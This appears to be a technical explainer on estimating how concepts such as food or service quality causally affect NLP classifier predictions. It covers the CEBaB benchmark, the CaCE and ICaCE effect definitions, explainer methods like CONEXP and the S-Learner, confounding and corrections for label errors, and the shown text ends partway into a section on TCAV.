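# Methods for estimating how concepts affect NLP model predictions: explainer complexity, model access and confounder control

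## What a concept effect is and how its explainers differ

Concept-based explanation methods explain the output of language models and text classifiers in terms people use themselves. A concept is a property that a text can express, such as food quality in a restaurant review or work experience in a job application, and it has a small set of possible values. The methods estimate how much a model's output would change if one concept had a different value and everything else stayed the same. The model whose output needs explaining is called the explained model, and the explainer is the method that produces the estimate, including any model it trains to do so.

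A sentiment classifier, here a model that assigns a probability to each star rating, might give most of its probability to four stars for the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The diner never wrote a review of the same meal with good service, so nobody can look up what the classifier would have predicted for it. But a person can write a plausible version, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Running the classifier on both texts and subtracting one output from the other gives an estimate of how the rude service affected the prediction. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink et al., 2022) uses these two sentences to illustrate a benchmark of thousands of such rewrites. Most people who want to explain a classifier have no rewrites, so an explainer has to estimate the difference without them.

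### From the restaurant to the prediction

The definition of a concept effect starts from a causal graph, a picture of what influences what when a review comes about:

experience (U) → concepts (C₁ … Cₖ) → text (X) → prediction

A diner's experience on a particular evening, U, determines the concepts, such as good food and bad service. The concepts and a variable V, which represents the circumstances of the writing, shape the text X. The explained model then turns the text into a vector of scores, one per class. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use the same graph and assume that U affects the text only through the concepts. With the four concepts of CEBaB (food, service, ambiance and noise), this can hold only roughly, because a complaint about the bill, for example, fits none of them.

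People know far more about the end of this chain than about its beginning. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), who worked with images, point out that the step from input to prediction can be inspected because anyone who has the model can run it. The earlier steps happen in the world and can't be rerun. For example, nobody can repeat a diner's evening with a politer waiter.

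An intervention sets one concept to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets everything that depends on the concept change in response. It is written do(C = c′), where c is the current value of the concept C and c′ is the target value. Intervening differs from selecting texts in which C already equals c′. Goyal and colleagues explain the difference with street photographs. Suppose cars and bicycles tend to appear together in a training set, with a correlation of 0.8, but a bicycle classifier has learned to ignore cars. Pictures with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing the cars out leaves the scores almost unchanged, which correctly shows that the classifier ignores cars. The same problem, called confounding, occurs with reviews. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, a plain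 comparison of reviews will attribute part of the food's effect to the service.

The do notation assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption might fail for concepts that exclude each other.

### The average effect and the individual effect

Goyal and colleagues introduced the causal concept effect, CaCE, as a difference between two averages:

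CaCE(C, c, c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

Here f(X) is the explained model's output on text X, and E is the average over all texts that the process in the graph could produce. For a change in service, one average is taken as if every diner had good service, and the other as if every diner had bad service. Statisticians call the difference between the two the average treatment effect. The concept is the treatment, like the drug in a medical trial, and the model's output is the outcome, like the patient's recovery.

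Abraham and colleagues work mainly with a version for a single text, the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE:

ICaCE(x, C, c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

The text x is the review the diner actually wrote, and u is the evening that led to it. The formula still includes an average because the same diner, after the same evening with a better waiter, could have described it in more than one way. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) treats ICaCE as a form of the individual treatment effect, which is the average treatment effect's counterpart for a single patient. Both CaCE and ICaCE are vectors with one entry per class. When the model outputs probabilities, the entries sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

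Whether CaCE or ICaCE matters depends on who wants the explanation. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model favours men in general needs CaCE, while an applicant the model rejected needs ICaCE. Abraham and colleagues built their benchmark around ICaCE because they considered the most practical question to be why a model gave its output for an actual input. They also define an absolute version of CaCE, which averages the sizes of the effects over all pairs of a concept's values to give each concept one overall weight. It needs absolute values because changing c to c′ and changing c′ to c have equal and opposite effects, which would cancel in a sum.

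### How CEBaB measures an individual effect

With an edited review x′ in hand, the measurement is a subtraction:

measured ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

Obtaining edits that change only one concept takes a lot of work. Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They had downloaded the reviews in 2010, and between 31 January and 24 February 2022 they paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite them. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the service positive or hiding any opinion of the food, and was told to keep everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

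Every concept has the value positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text does not express the concept. Gat and colleagues estimate the effects of 24 interventions, six possible changes for each of the four concepts. Crowdworkers also supplied the labels. Five of them rated each text from one to five stars, and five judged each concept label. A label chosen by at least three of the five counts as the majority label. In one original review that Abraham and colleagues print, a diner complains that a restaurant had overbooked and ignored a reservation. All five workers marked the service as negative. Four gave the review one star and the fifth gave it two.

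Effects are measured on edit pairs, which are two texts that descend from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. There are 3,505 such pairs for food and 1,613 for noise. The majority label matches the editing goal in 99% of the edits, which shows that the workers changed what they meant to change but is weaker evidence about what else they changed. One pair in the development set consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved" in place of "hated". The majority labels record this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, but the edit reverses the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating rises from one star to five.

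Wording also adds some noise, because each edit is one sample from the many reviews that the ICaCE formula averages over. The dataset has 176 cases in which the same review was edited twice toward the same goal, and in most of them the two final ratings differ by at most one star. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call human-written counterfactuals an imperfect proxy and generate theirs from an explicit causal model instead.

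Averaging the measured effects over all pairs with the same change gives an estimate of CaCE. Abraham and colleagues did this for BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, after training it further to predict the star ratings. The table compares the average change in BERT's predicted stars with the average change in human ratings.

| Concept | Negative to positive: raters / BERT | Negative to unknown: raters / BERT | Positive to unknown: raters / BERT |
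|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 / 1.90 | 1.37 / 1.00 | −1.02 / −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 / 1.42 | 0.91 / 0.89 | −0.53 / −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 / 1.27 | 0.91 / 0.79 | −0.50 / −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.44 | −0.47 / −0.23 |

Food has the largest effect and noise the smallest for both BERT and the human raters, and Abraham and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The effects match less closely for service, where a change from bad to good moves BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and the human raters' by 0.98. An accurate explainer of BERT should return a figure near 1.42, because it estimates the concept's effect on the model, which can be larger than the effect on people.

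Training on the edited texts could also distort the test, because a classifier that sees an original together with its edits may learn a concept's effect directly from comparing them. Ordinary training data rarely allow this comparison. Abraham and colleagues therefore released two training sets. The inclusive set holds all 11,728 texts outside the development and test sets. The exclusive set holds 1,755 texts, one from each family, meaning an original and its edits. They trained the explained models on the exclusive set, and none of the explainers they compared used the edited training texts. Some later explainers do learn from edits of the same original, which gives them information that the 2022 methods lacked. Neither training set contains a text from the same family as a test review.

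### Three ways to score an estimate

An explainer takes the original text, along with whatever it needs to know about the change, and returns an estimated effect. ICaCE error is the distance between the estimate and the measured effect, averaged over the set D of test pairs:

ICaCE error = (1 / |D|) × Σ Dist(measured ICaCE, estimated ICaCE)

Abraham and colleagues report the error, where lower is better, for three choices of Dist. Here m is the measured effect, e is the estimate, and ‖m‖ is the length of m, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

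- Cosine distance, 1 − (m · e) / (‖m‖ ‖e‖), compares directions and ignores size. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one, with 1 for two effects at right angles.
- L2 distance, ‖m − e‖, is the ordinary straight-line distance and depends on both direction and size.
- Norm difference, | ‖m‖ − ‖e‖ |, compares sizes and ignores direction.

For example, a classifier might assign a review with bad service the probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) for positive, neutral and negative, and assign the version edited to have good service (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The measured effect is the difference, (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), which has a length of about 0.79. Three possible estimates score as follows.

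| Estimate | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.3): half the size | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6): signs reversed | 2 | 1.57 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0): no effect at all | undefined | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Cosine distance scores the half-sized estimate as perfect, and norm difference does the same for the reversed estimate, even though it implies that good service would have made the prediction worse. Cosine distance is enough to tell which way a concept pushes the model, but comparing the strength of several concepts requires L2 distance or norm difference. The bottom row provides a baseline for L2 scores in general. An explainer that always returned zero would have an L2 error equal to the average length of the measured effects, so any method with a higher error is worse than no estimate. Toker and colleagues average the three distances into one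 number, which shortens tables but hides whether a poor score comes from the direction or the size of the estimate.

### Seven methods and five attributes

Abraham and colleagues compared seven ways of producing an estimate:

- Approx, short for approximate counterfactuals, substitutes another diner's review that has the desired concept values.
- CONEXP, for conditional expectation, subtracts the average output on texts with value c from the average output on texts with value c′.
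- S-Learner is a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the concept values.
- TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the model's internal space.
- ConceptSHAP divides a prediction among the concepts with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result.
- INLP, for Iterative Nullspace Projection, strips the linear traces of a concept from the model's internal vector for a text.
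- CausaLM retrains the language model so that its internal vectors no longer carry the concept.

They sorted the methods by five attributes, which the following table reproduces.

| Method | Complexity of the explainer | Access to the explained model | Concept labels needed at test time | Counterfactual representation | Confounder control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | None | None | All concepts (predicted by a classifier) | No | No |
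| CONEXP | None | None | c and c′ | No | No |
| S-Learner | Linear | None | All concepts (predicted by a classifier) | No | Yes |
| TCAV | Linear | Weights | None | No | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Linear | Weights | None | No | No |
| INLP | Linear | Weights | None | Yes | No |
| CausaLM | Same as the explained model | Training regime | None | Yes | Yes |

Complexity refers to the models that the explainer itself uses. Approx and CONEXP fit no models of their own and only subtract outputs. A linear explainer fits a weighted sum of its inputs, or a flat boundary between texts that express a concept and texts that do not. CausaLM trains a network as large as the one it explains. The table slightly understates the complexity of Approx and S-Learner, because both take their concept values from separate classifiers. Wu and colleagues use a fine-tuned BERT model as the classifier in their version of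 S-Learner.

Access has three levels. "None" means the user can only send texts to the model and get scores back. "Weights" means the user has the model's parameters and can read or alter the vectors it computes between input and output. "Training regime" means the user can repeat the model's training with an extra objective, which requires suitable data and computing time in addition to the weights. Four of the seven methods cannot be used on a proprietary model that customers reach only through a web interface. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless call all seven model-agnostic, in the sense that the explanation is separate from the model. Gat and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for explanations from counterfactual texts that do not depend on the explained model.

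The column on concept labels shows what the user must supply about the text being explained. CONEXP needs only the current and target values, so it returns the same estimate for every review with the same change. Approx and S-Learner need the values of all four concepts. The other methods need no labels, which is convenient, but TCAV's formula contains the concept and the text without a target value, so its estimate is the same whether the service turns from bad to good or goes unmentioned. These methods also avoid labels only at test time, since TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM all learned their concepts from labelled texts beforehand.

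A counterfactual representation is an internal vector that represents the text with the concept changed or removed. INLP and CausaLM construct one and pass it to a classifier in place of the original vector. In Abraham and colleagues' setup, both can only remove a concept. They suit changes whose target value is "unknown", such as removing any mention of the waiter from a review, but cannot represent a change from a rude waiter to a friendly one.

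Methods marked as having confounder control guard against mistaking another concept's effect for that of the concept under study. S-Learner includes the other concepts in its regression, and CausaLM preserves information about one correlated concept while it removes the target. The "no" for Approx is debatable because its substitute review must match the desired text on all four concepts, at least according to the classifier's predictions, and matching on other variables is a common way to limit confounding.

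All three methods that use only the model's outputs need concept values at test time, while the four that access its internals or retrain it need none. If one group is more accurate, comparing these seven methods alone cannot show whether the concept values or the type of access made the difference.

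## Confounding between concepts: the difference in means and the S-Learner

Two of the seven methods, CONEXP and the S-Learner, need only a collection of texts, the explained model's output on each text, and concept labels. Both calculate their estimates from the outputs and labels alone, so a reader can check them by hand. The S-Learner is designed to correct for concepts that tend to occur together, and CONEXP is not.

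### The difference in means

In symbols, CONEXP is the difference between two average outputs:

CONEXP(C, c, c′) = E[ f(X) | C = c′ ] − E[ f(X) | C = c ]

The vertical bar means "among texts where". The formula is the CaCE formula without the do operator. Goyal and colleagues proposed it for concepts that are either present or absent, and called it a non-causal baseline. For CEBaB's four concepts, the explainer is a list of twelve vectors, one for each pair of values of each concept. A change in the opposite direction reverses the vector's sign.

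Consider 100 restaurant reviews in which good food and good service usually go together. To keep the arithmetic short, each concept is either good or bad, and the explained model outputs a single number:

f = 0.1 + 0.5 (if the food is good) + 0.3 (if the service is good)

| Reviews | Food | Service | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Good | Good | 0.9 |
| 10 | Good | Bad | 0.6 |
| 10 | Bad | Good | 0.4 |
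| 40 | Bad | Bad | 0.1 |

Better food raises the output by 0.5 in every review, so the true effect is 0.5. The average output is (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6) / 50 = 0.84 for the reviews with good food and (10 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.16 for the rest. CONEXP returns the difference, 0.68. The extra 0.18 comes from the service, which is good in 80% of the reviews with good food and only 20% of the others. Multiplying that gap of 0.6 by the service effect of 0.3 gives 0.18.

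The error can also go the other way. Suppose popular kitchens had overworked waiters, so that 40 reviews had good food only, 40 had good service only, 10 had both and 10 had neither. CONEXP would then return 0.32.

Goyal and colleagues measured this error on synthetic images of a single bar, which a small network classified as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's output, so the true effect of colour was 0.00, but CONEXP gave 0.21. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a network that uses only orientation will score red bars about 0.20 higher for "horizontal", which is close to the CONEXP result. In a test with photographs of bathrooms and showers, they pasted an object into 60% of one class and 40%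 of the other. The object's true effect was 0.13, and CONEXP gave 0.23.

### Comparing reviews with the same service

A confounder influences both the concept studied and the rest of the text, so that its effect can look like the concept's. In CEBaB's causal graph, the diner's experience plays this role. A well-run restaurant tends to have good cooks and good waiters, and the service then affects the review separately from the food:

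food ← experience → service → text → prediction

Statisticians call this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the food. The path makes food and prediction correlate even if food has no effect on the model. Nobody can hold a diner's experience fixed, but holding the service fixed also blocks the path. People therefore often call service a confounder, although it does not affect the quality of the food.

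Back-door adjustment compares texts that share the same values of the blocking concepts, and then averages over those values:

E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[ f(X) | C = c′, Z = z ]

Here Z is the set of concepts held fixed, and the sum runs over every combination z of their values. P(Z = z) is the share of all texts with that combination. Subtracting the same expression for c gives CaCE. In the example, the effect of food is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 among reviews with good service and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 among reviews with bad service. Each group contains half of the reviews, so the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true effect.

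The two methods weight the service levels differently. CONEXP implicitly weights each level by its share among the reviews with good food, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Back-door adjustment uses the shares among all reviews, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. For bad food, back-door adjustment gives 0.25 and CONEXP gives 0.16.

The formula is valid if Z blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the studied concept influences. Every combination z must also occur with both values of the concept, a condition called overlap. The correction in the example depends on the 20 reviews in which food and service disagree. If every restaurant with good food also had good service, no amount of data could separate the two effects. Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of concepts grows. Four concepts with three values each have 81 combinations, so CEBaB's exclusive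 training set of 1,755 texts averages about 22 per combination. Rare combinations have far fewer because the texts are spread unevenly.

### Mediators and colliders

Holding more concepts fixed does not always improve an estimate. A mediator is a concept that the studied concept changes and that in turn changes the text. In Toker and colleagues' CV-screening dataset, gender influences the hiring label only through mediators such as education and work experience. Suppose that 70% of the men and 40% of the women in such a dataset have long work experience, and that a screening model adds 0.4 to its output for long experience but does not use gender directly. Changing an applicant's gender from female to male, and letting work experience change accordingly, raises the output by (0.7 − 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.12 on average, which is the total effect of gender. Comparing men and women with the same experience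 gives zero, which is the direct effect.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The direct effect is how much gender itself changes the model's prediction. The total effect also includes the change that comes through applicants' work experience, so measuring it requires letting work experience vary with gender. Gat and colleagues hold confounders fixed in both cases, and hold mediators fixed only when they want the direct effect. In CEBaB's graph no concept influences another, so the total and direct effects are the same.

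A collider is a variable that two other variables influence. Holding it fixed can create a false association between them. Suppose food and service are unrelated, with 25 reviews for each of the four combinations, and the model is the same as before. CONEXP then gives the correct answer of 0.5. Now suppose diners leave a large tip whenever the food or the service is good, and an analyst studies only these diners' reviews. In this group, everyone who had bad food had good service, since they would not have left a large tip otherwise. The average output is 0.75 for good food and 0.4 for bad food, so the estimate falls to 0.35.

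In restaurant data, the star rating is a collider because food and service both influence it. An analyst who compares only four-star reviews therefore has the same problem as with the tips. In the disease-detection dataset from Toker and colleagues, by contrast, the label is among the variables to hold fixed, because the disease causes the symptoms and so confounds any two of them.

Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, show that whether to control for a variable depends on the direction of causation. They had GPT-2 complete short sentences about the weather, a choice between the gym and an outdoor run, and a marathon time. In one causal graph, the weather influenced both the exercise and the marathon time. In the other, unrealistic graph, the exercise and the marathon time both influenced the weather. They generated 1,000 observations from each graph and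 estimated the effect of the exercise on the marathon time. Controlling for the weather made the estimate more accurate in the first graph but not in the second. An analyst therefore has to decide on a causal graph before choosing which variables to control for.

### How the S-Learner works

With two concepts, an analyst can adjust by sorting reviews into groups. With four, many groups become too small, and the S-Learner uses a regression instead. The version that Abraham and colleagues tested works as follows:

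1. Run the explained model on every training text and record its output.
2. Fit one logistic regression, g, that predicts this output from the labels of all four concepts.
3. Take the concept labels z of the review to be explained, and calculate the output that g predicts for them.
4. Switch the studied concept's label from c to c′, calculate the prediction again, and subtract.

Estimated effect = g(z with C = c′) − g(z)

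An ordinary linear regression on the 100 reviews exactly recovers the model's three numbers (0.1, 0.5 and 0.3). It predicts 0.4 for a review with bad food and good service, and 0.9 when the food label is switched to good. The difference is the correct 0.5. Service contributes the same amount to both predictions, so it cancels. Without the service label, the regression's food coefficient would be 0.68, the same as CONEXP's estimate. The confounder control therefore comes entirely from the labels of the other concepts.

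A logistic regression adds up the concepts' contributions on the log-odds scale, then converts the total into a probability. A contribution of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.88 only to 0.98. Unlike CONEXP's estimate, the S-Learner's therefore depends on the review's other labels, and a better food label raises the probability less when those labels already make it high.

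Abraham and colleagues compare the S-Learner to LIME, a widely used technique for explaining single predictions. LIME removes words from a text, collects the explained model's outputs on the altered versions, and fits a simple model to them. The S-Learner also approximates a complicated model with a simple one, but its simple model uses concepts instead of words and covers the whole dataset instead of variations of one text. LIME can remove one word without removing another, while the S-Learner is limited to the combinations of concepts that diners happened to write about, so it has to deal with confounding.

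### Its origin in metalearners

The S-Learner comes from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes it as one of several metalearners, which are procedures that turn any method for predicting an outcome into a method for estimating a treatment effect. The "S" stands for "single" because the S-Learner uses a single regression with the treatment as one of its inputs.

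The T-learner uses two regressions. To estimate the effect of food, an analyst would fit one to the reviews with good food and another to those with bad food, with the other concepts as inputs to both. The estimate is the difference between their predictions for the same review. Each regression can have its own coefficient for service, so the estimated effect of food can vary with the service. But each is fitted to less data and has its own errors. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026), a paper on estimating such varying effects, warns that the T-learner is prone to bias when the true effect is close to zero.

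The X-learner, which Künzel and colleagues introduced, is meant for groups of very different sizes, such as the 1,365 CEBaB texts that are positive about noise and the 5,883 that express no opinion on it. It starts with the same two regressions as the T-learner. For each text in the small group, it subtracts the output that the large group's regression predicts for the same labels from the model's actual output. It does the reverse for the large group, so every text gets a rough estimate of the effect. It then fits a new regression to each group's estimates and takes a weighted average of the two regressions' predictions. When one group is tiny, nearly all the weight goes to the estimates for that group's texts, because they rely on the large group's regression, which is fitted to much more data.

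In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, each of the three metalearners performed best in some settings. The differences between them can disappear in large samples. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 38,218 American voters received a letter that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, while 191,243 received no letter. The S-Learner's and T-learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99. In smaller samples simulated from the same experiment, the S-Learner and X-learner were more accurate than the T-learner. CEBaB's training set is small, so the simple S-Learner was a reasonable choice for it, but Abraham and colleagues did not test the alternatives.

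### What a regression on labels misses

A linear S-Learner assumes that each concept contributes the same amount regardless of the others. Suppose instead that the model outputs 0.1 for bad food whatever the service, 0.4 for good food with bad service, and 0.9 when both are good. The effect of food is then 0.3 with bad service and 0.8 with good service. A linear regression on the same 100 reviews returns 0.55 for all of them, which is the correct average but is off by 0.25 for every review. A logistic regression lets the effect vary somewhat, but only in the way set by the shape of its curve. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), a study of two large medical trials, describes two common remedies: adding products of the treatment and the other inputs to the regression, or using a nonlinear model.

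The S-Learner can also underestimate small effects. Many regression methods shrink coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting, and the S-Learner treats the studied concept like any other input. According to Künzel and colleagues, some methods, such as the lasso and random forests, can drop the treatment from the model altogether. This helps if the true effect is zero, but in one of their two field experiments they found that the S-Learner can be biased towards zero. Among CEBaB's concepts, the risk is greatest for noise, which has the smallest effect. Wu and colleagues used scikit-learn's default logistic regression, which applies a mild penalty to large coefficients. The penalty probably makes little difference with 1,755 texts and only four concepts, but it could matter with a few dozen labelled texts.

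Confounders without labels are a more serious problem. Künzel and colleagues assume there are none, and Goyal and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the confounders of a concept in natural images. Price is a plausible example. Expensive restaurants may have better food, and their reviews may contain remarks about the bill that also affect the classifier's prediction. The estimated effect of food from a regression without a price label will then include part of the price effect, just as the regression without a service label gave 0.68.

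The S-Learner represents a text only by its labels, which limits its accuracy even when there is no confounding. CEBaB contains the sentence "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Most of the crowdworkers labelled its food as negative. An edit that changed "average" to "above average" made the food positive and raised the typical human rating from two stars to three. Another review with negative food described the pasta as "flavorless and rubbery", and the edit that made its food positive raised the rating from one star to three. If two such reviews share all four labels, the S-Learner gives them the same estimate. This estimate is an average effect for all reviews with those labels, so some error in ICaCE will remain even if the average is exactly right.

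### Adjusting for the text itself

One way to handle unlabelled confounders is to adjust for the text. Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) did this in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, using 677,210 reviews of American schools to estimate how factors such as bullying and the quality of the administration affect a school's average rating. Their outcome is a human rating rather than a model's prediction, but the confounding is similar. Reviews that praise a school's teaching may also mention its many clubs, and both may reflect a wealthy neighbourhood.

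Li and colleagues used keywords to find the reviews that discuss a factor, and used these reviews to decide whether a school counted as treated. They then trained a small language model to predict both the treatment and the rating from the school's remaining reviews. When they added an artificial confounder to the data and strengthened it, the accuracy of the treatment predictions rose from about 62% to 83%. They suggest using this accuracy to gauge how much confounding a real dataset contains. The same check works on the 100 restaurant reviews, where guessing the food from the service is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

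Someone explaining a prediction for a single review has no other reviews of the same evening to use in adjusting for confounders, and the text that reveals the confounders also states the concept. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) shows that a representation learned from the full text can encode the treatment so clearly that the treated and untreated texts no longer overlap, which leaves no comparable texts for the adjustment. The paper proposes masking the words that define the treatment before learning the representation, which reduced the bias in simulations. This suits concepts that depend on a known list of words, but a complaint about service, such as "we waited an hour for the menu", can take too many forms to list.

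*Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) compares the S-Learner with double machine learning, which fits one model for the outcome and another for the treatment, then combines them so that small errors in either largely cancel. In a simulation with X-ray images, the S-Learner remained biased with all three kinds of regression tested, while double machine learning with neural networks gave unbiased estimates.

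### When the labels are wrong

Labels for the confounders help only to the extent that they are correct. Suppose that the food labels in the 100 reviews are right but a classifier flips 20% of the service labels at random. Among the 50 reviews with good food, 34 now have the label "good service", and 32 of these really had good service. Among the 50 with bad food, 16 have the label, but only 8 really had good service. A comparison within the label "good service" therefore compares a group with 94% good service to one with 50%. The difference in output is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.94 − 0.50) = 0.63. The reviews labelled "bad service" give the same result, so the adjusted estimate is 0.63, which retains almost three quarters of the original bias.

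The next table shows what a linear S-Learner would return for both concepts if the errors affected different labels.

| Labels flipped at random | Estimated effect of food | Estimated effect of service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% of service labels | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 20% of food labels | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 20% of both, independently | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Errors in a concept's labels weaken its own estimated effect and shift some of it to the correlated concept. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), a paper on measurement error, describes the same pattern for linear regression in general. In the third row, the errors make service wrongly appear more important than food. In the last row, the estimate for service is almost right only because two errors happen to cancel, so an accurate-looking estimate for one concept doesn't show that the others are accurate.

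CEBaB's S-Learner relies on predicted labels. The BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained to recognise the concepts reached a macro-F1 of 0.87 on the test set. Macro-F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how often the classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, averaged equally over the classes. It is not the same as accuracy, but if a score of 0.87 meant that the classifier flipped 13% of the service labels at random, the estimate for food in the example would be 0.60, and more than half of the bias would return.

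How much of this applies to CEBaB depends on when the predicted labels are used. Abraham and colleagues describe fitting the regression to human labels and using predicted labels only at test time. The classifier's errors then don't affect the coefficients. In a linear regression, any mistakes about the other three concepts also cancel in the subtraction, but a mistake about the studied concept does not. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the food is already good, the S-Learner will estimate that making it good has no effect. Wu and colleagues instead describe fitting the regression to predicted labels, which would distort the coefficients as in the table. But the two papers report identical errors for the S-Learner on all four explained models, so the two teams may have used the same program and described it differently.

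*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) supports the use of true labels in training. It covers cases where the true confounders are available during training but only text is available at inference time. The paper proves that adjusting for the text alone gives biased estimates if the text leaves out relevant information. Its method first learns how the outcome depends on the true confounders, then learns to work from the text.

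Adjusting with imperfect labels is still usually better than not adjusting. In the example, 0.63 is closer to the truth than CONEXP's 0.68. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2020) examines when this holds for a confounder with two values and random label errors. In most of its randomly generated cases, adjusting with the imperfect labels gave an estimate between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect. CEBaB's concepts have three values, so this result may not hold for them.

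A text classifier's errors are also unlikely to be random. The concept classifier and the explained model take the same text as input, and both may misclassify the same sarcastic remark about a waiter. The mislabelled reviews will then tend to be those on which the explained model's output is also unusual. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling texts with language models, warns that errors related to the variables under study can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which the true effect is 1.0. Random errors in recording the outcome reduced the estimate to 0.62, but when the annotator missed harmful events mainly in the control group, the estimate was 1.43.

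A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the effect estimates. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) compared the two across many simulated datasets and found that better classification did not reliably lead to smaller errors in the causal estimates.

### Correcting for known label errors

If researchers know the error rates, they can undo much of the damage. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) proposed treating a text classifier as an imprecise measuring instrument and applying established corrections for measurement error.

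The 100 reviews show how such a correction can work without identifying which labels are wrong. Of the 50 reviews with good food, 34 have the label "good service". If s of the 50 truly had good service, and the classifier flips 20% of the labels, then 0.8s + 0.2(50 − s) = 34, which gives s = 40. The same reasoning applies to the model's outputs, which add up to 30 for the 34 reviews labelled "good service" and to 12 for the other 16. Solving a similar pair of equations gives totals of 36 for the 40 reviews that truly had good service and 6 for the 10 that did not. The averages are therefore 0.9 and 0.6, as in the original table. Repeating the calculation for the reviews with bad food gives 0.4 and 0.1, and the adjusted effect of food is again 0.5.

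Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, developed such a correction for regression coefficients. It requires the true frequency of each category and the probability of each kind of labelling error but, like the calculation above, no true labels for individual cases.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to measure the error rates by checking a sample of labels by hand. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a procedure for such audits and notes that false alarms are much easier to measure than misses. If a classifier finds 50 reviews that praise a restaurant's quiet rooms, a person can read them all and count the mistakes. The reviews it missed are scattered among thousands of others, so a random sample will contain very few.

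Other methods don't need a detailed model of the errors. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses several measurements of the same variable to correct for the errors in each. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview quality that used language models as judges, applied simulation extrapolation. The researchers added extra noise to the judges' scores, measured how the estimates changed, and extrapolated back to what the estimates would be with no noise. Their main conclusion held, but some smaller effects were no longer statistically significant.

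CEBaB's human labels make any of these corrections easy to try on the S-Learner. The corrections would improve the regression's coefficients and the estimates of CaCE, but they would not fix the labels of individual reviews. If the classifier mislabeled a review, the estimate of ICaCE for that review would still start from the wrong current value of the concept.

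## Concept directions inside the model: TCAV and ConceptSHAP

Unlike CONEXP and the S-Learner, TCAV and ConceptSHAP use the explained model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. At each layer, a text's activations form a vector, and both methods represent a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors.

### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst takes these steps:

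1. Run the network on images that show stripes and on random images, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface.
3. Take the vector v that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move along v.
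5. Report the share of the photographs for which it rises.

Step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

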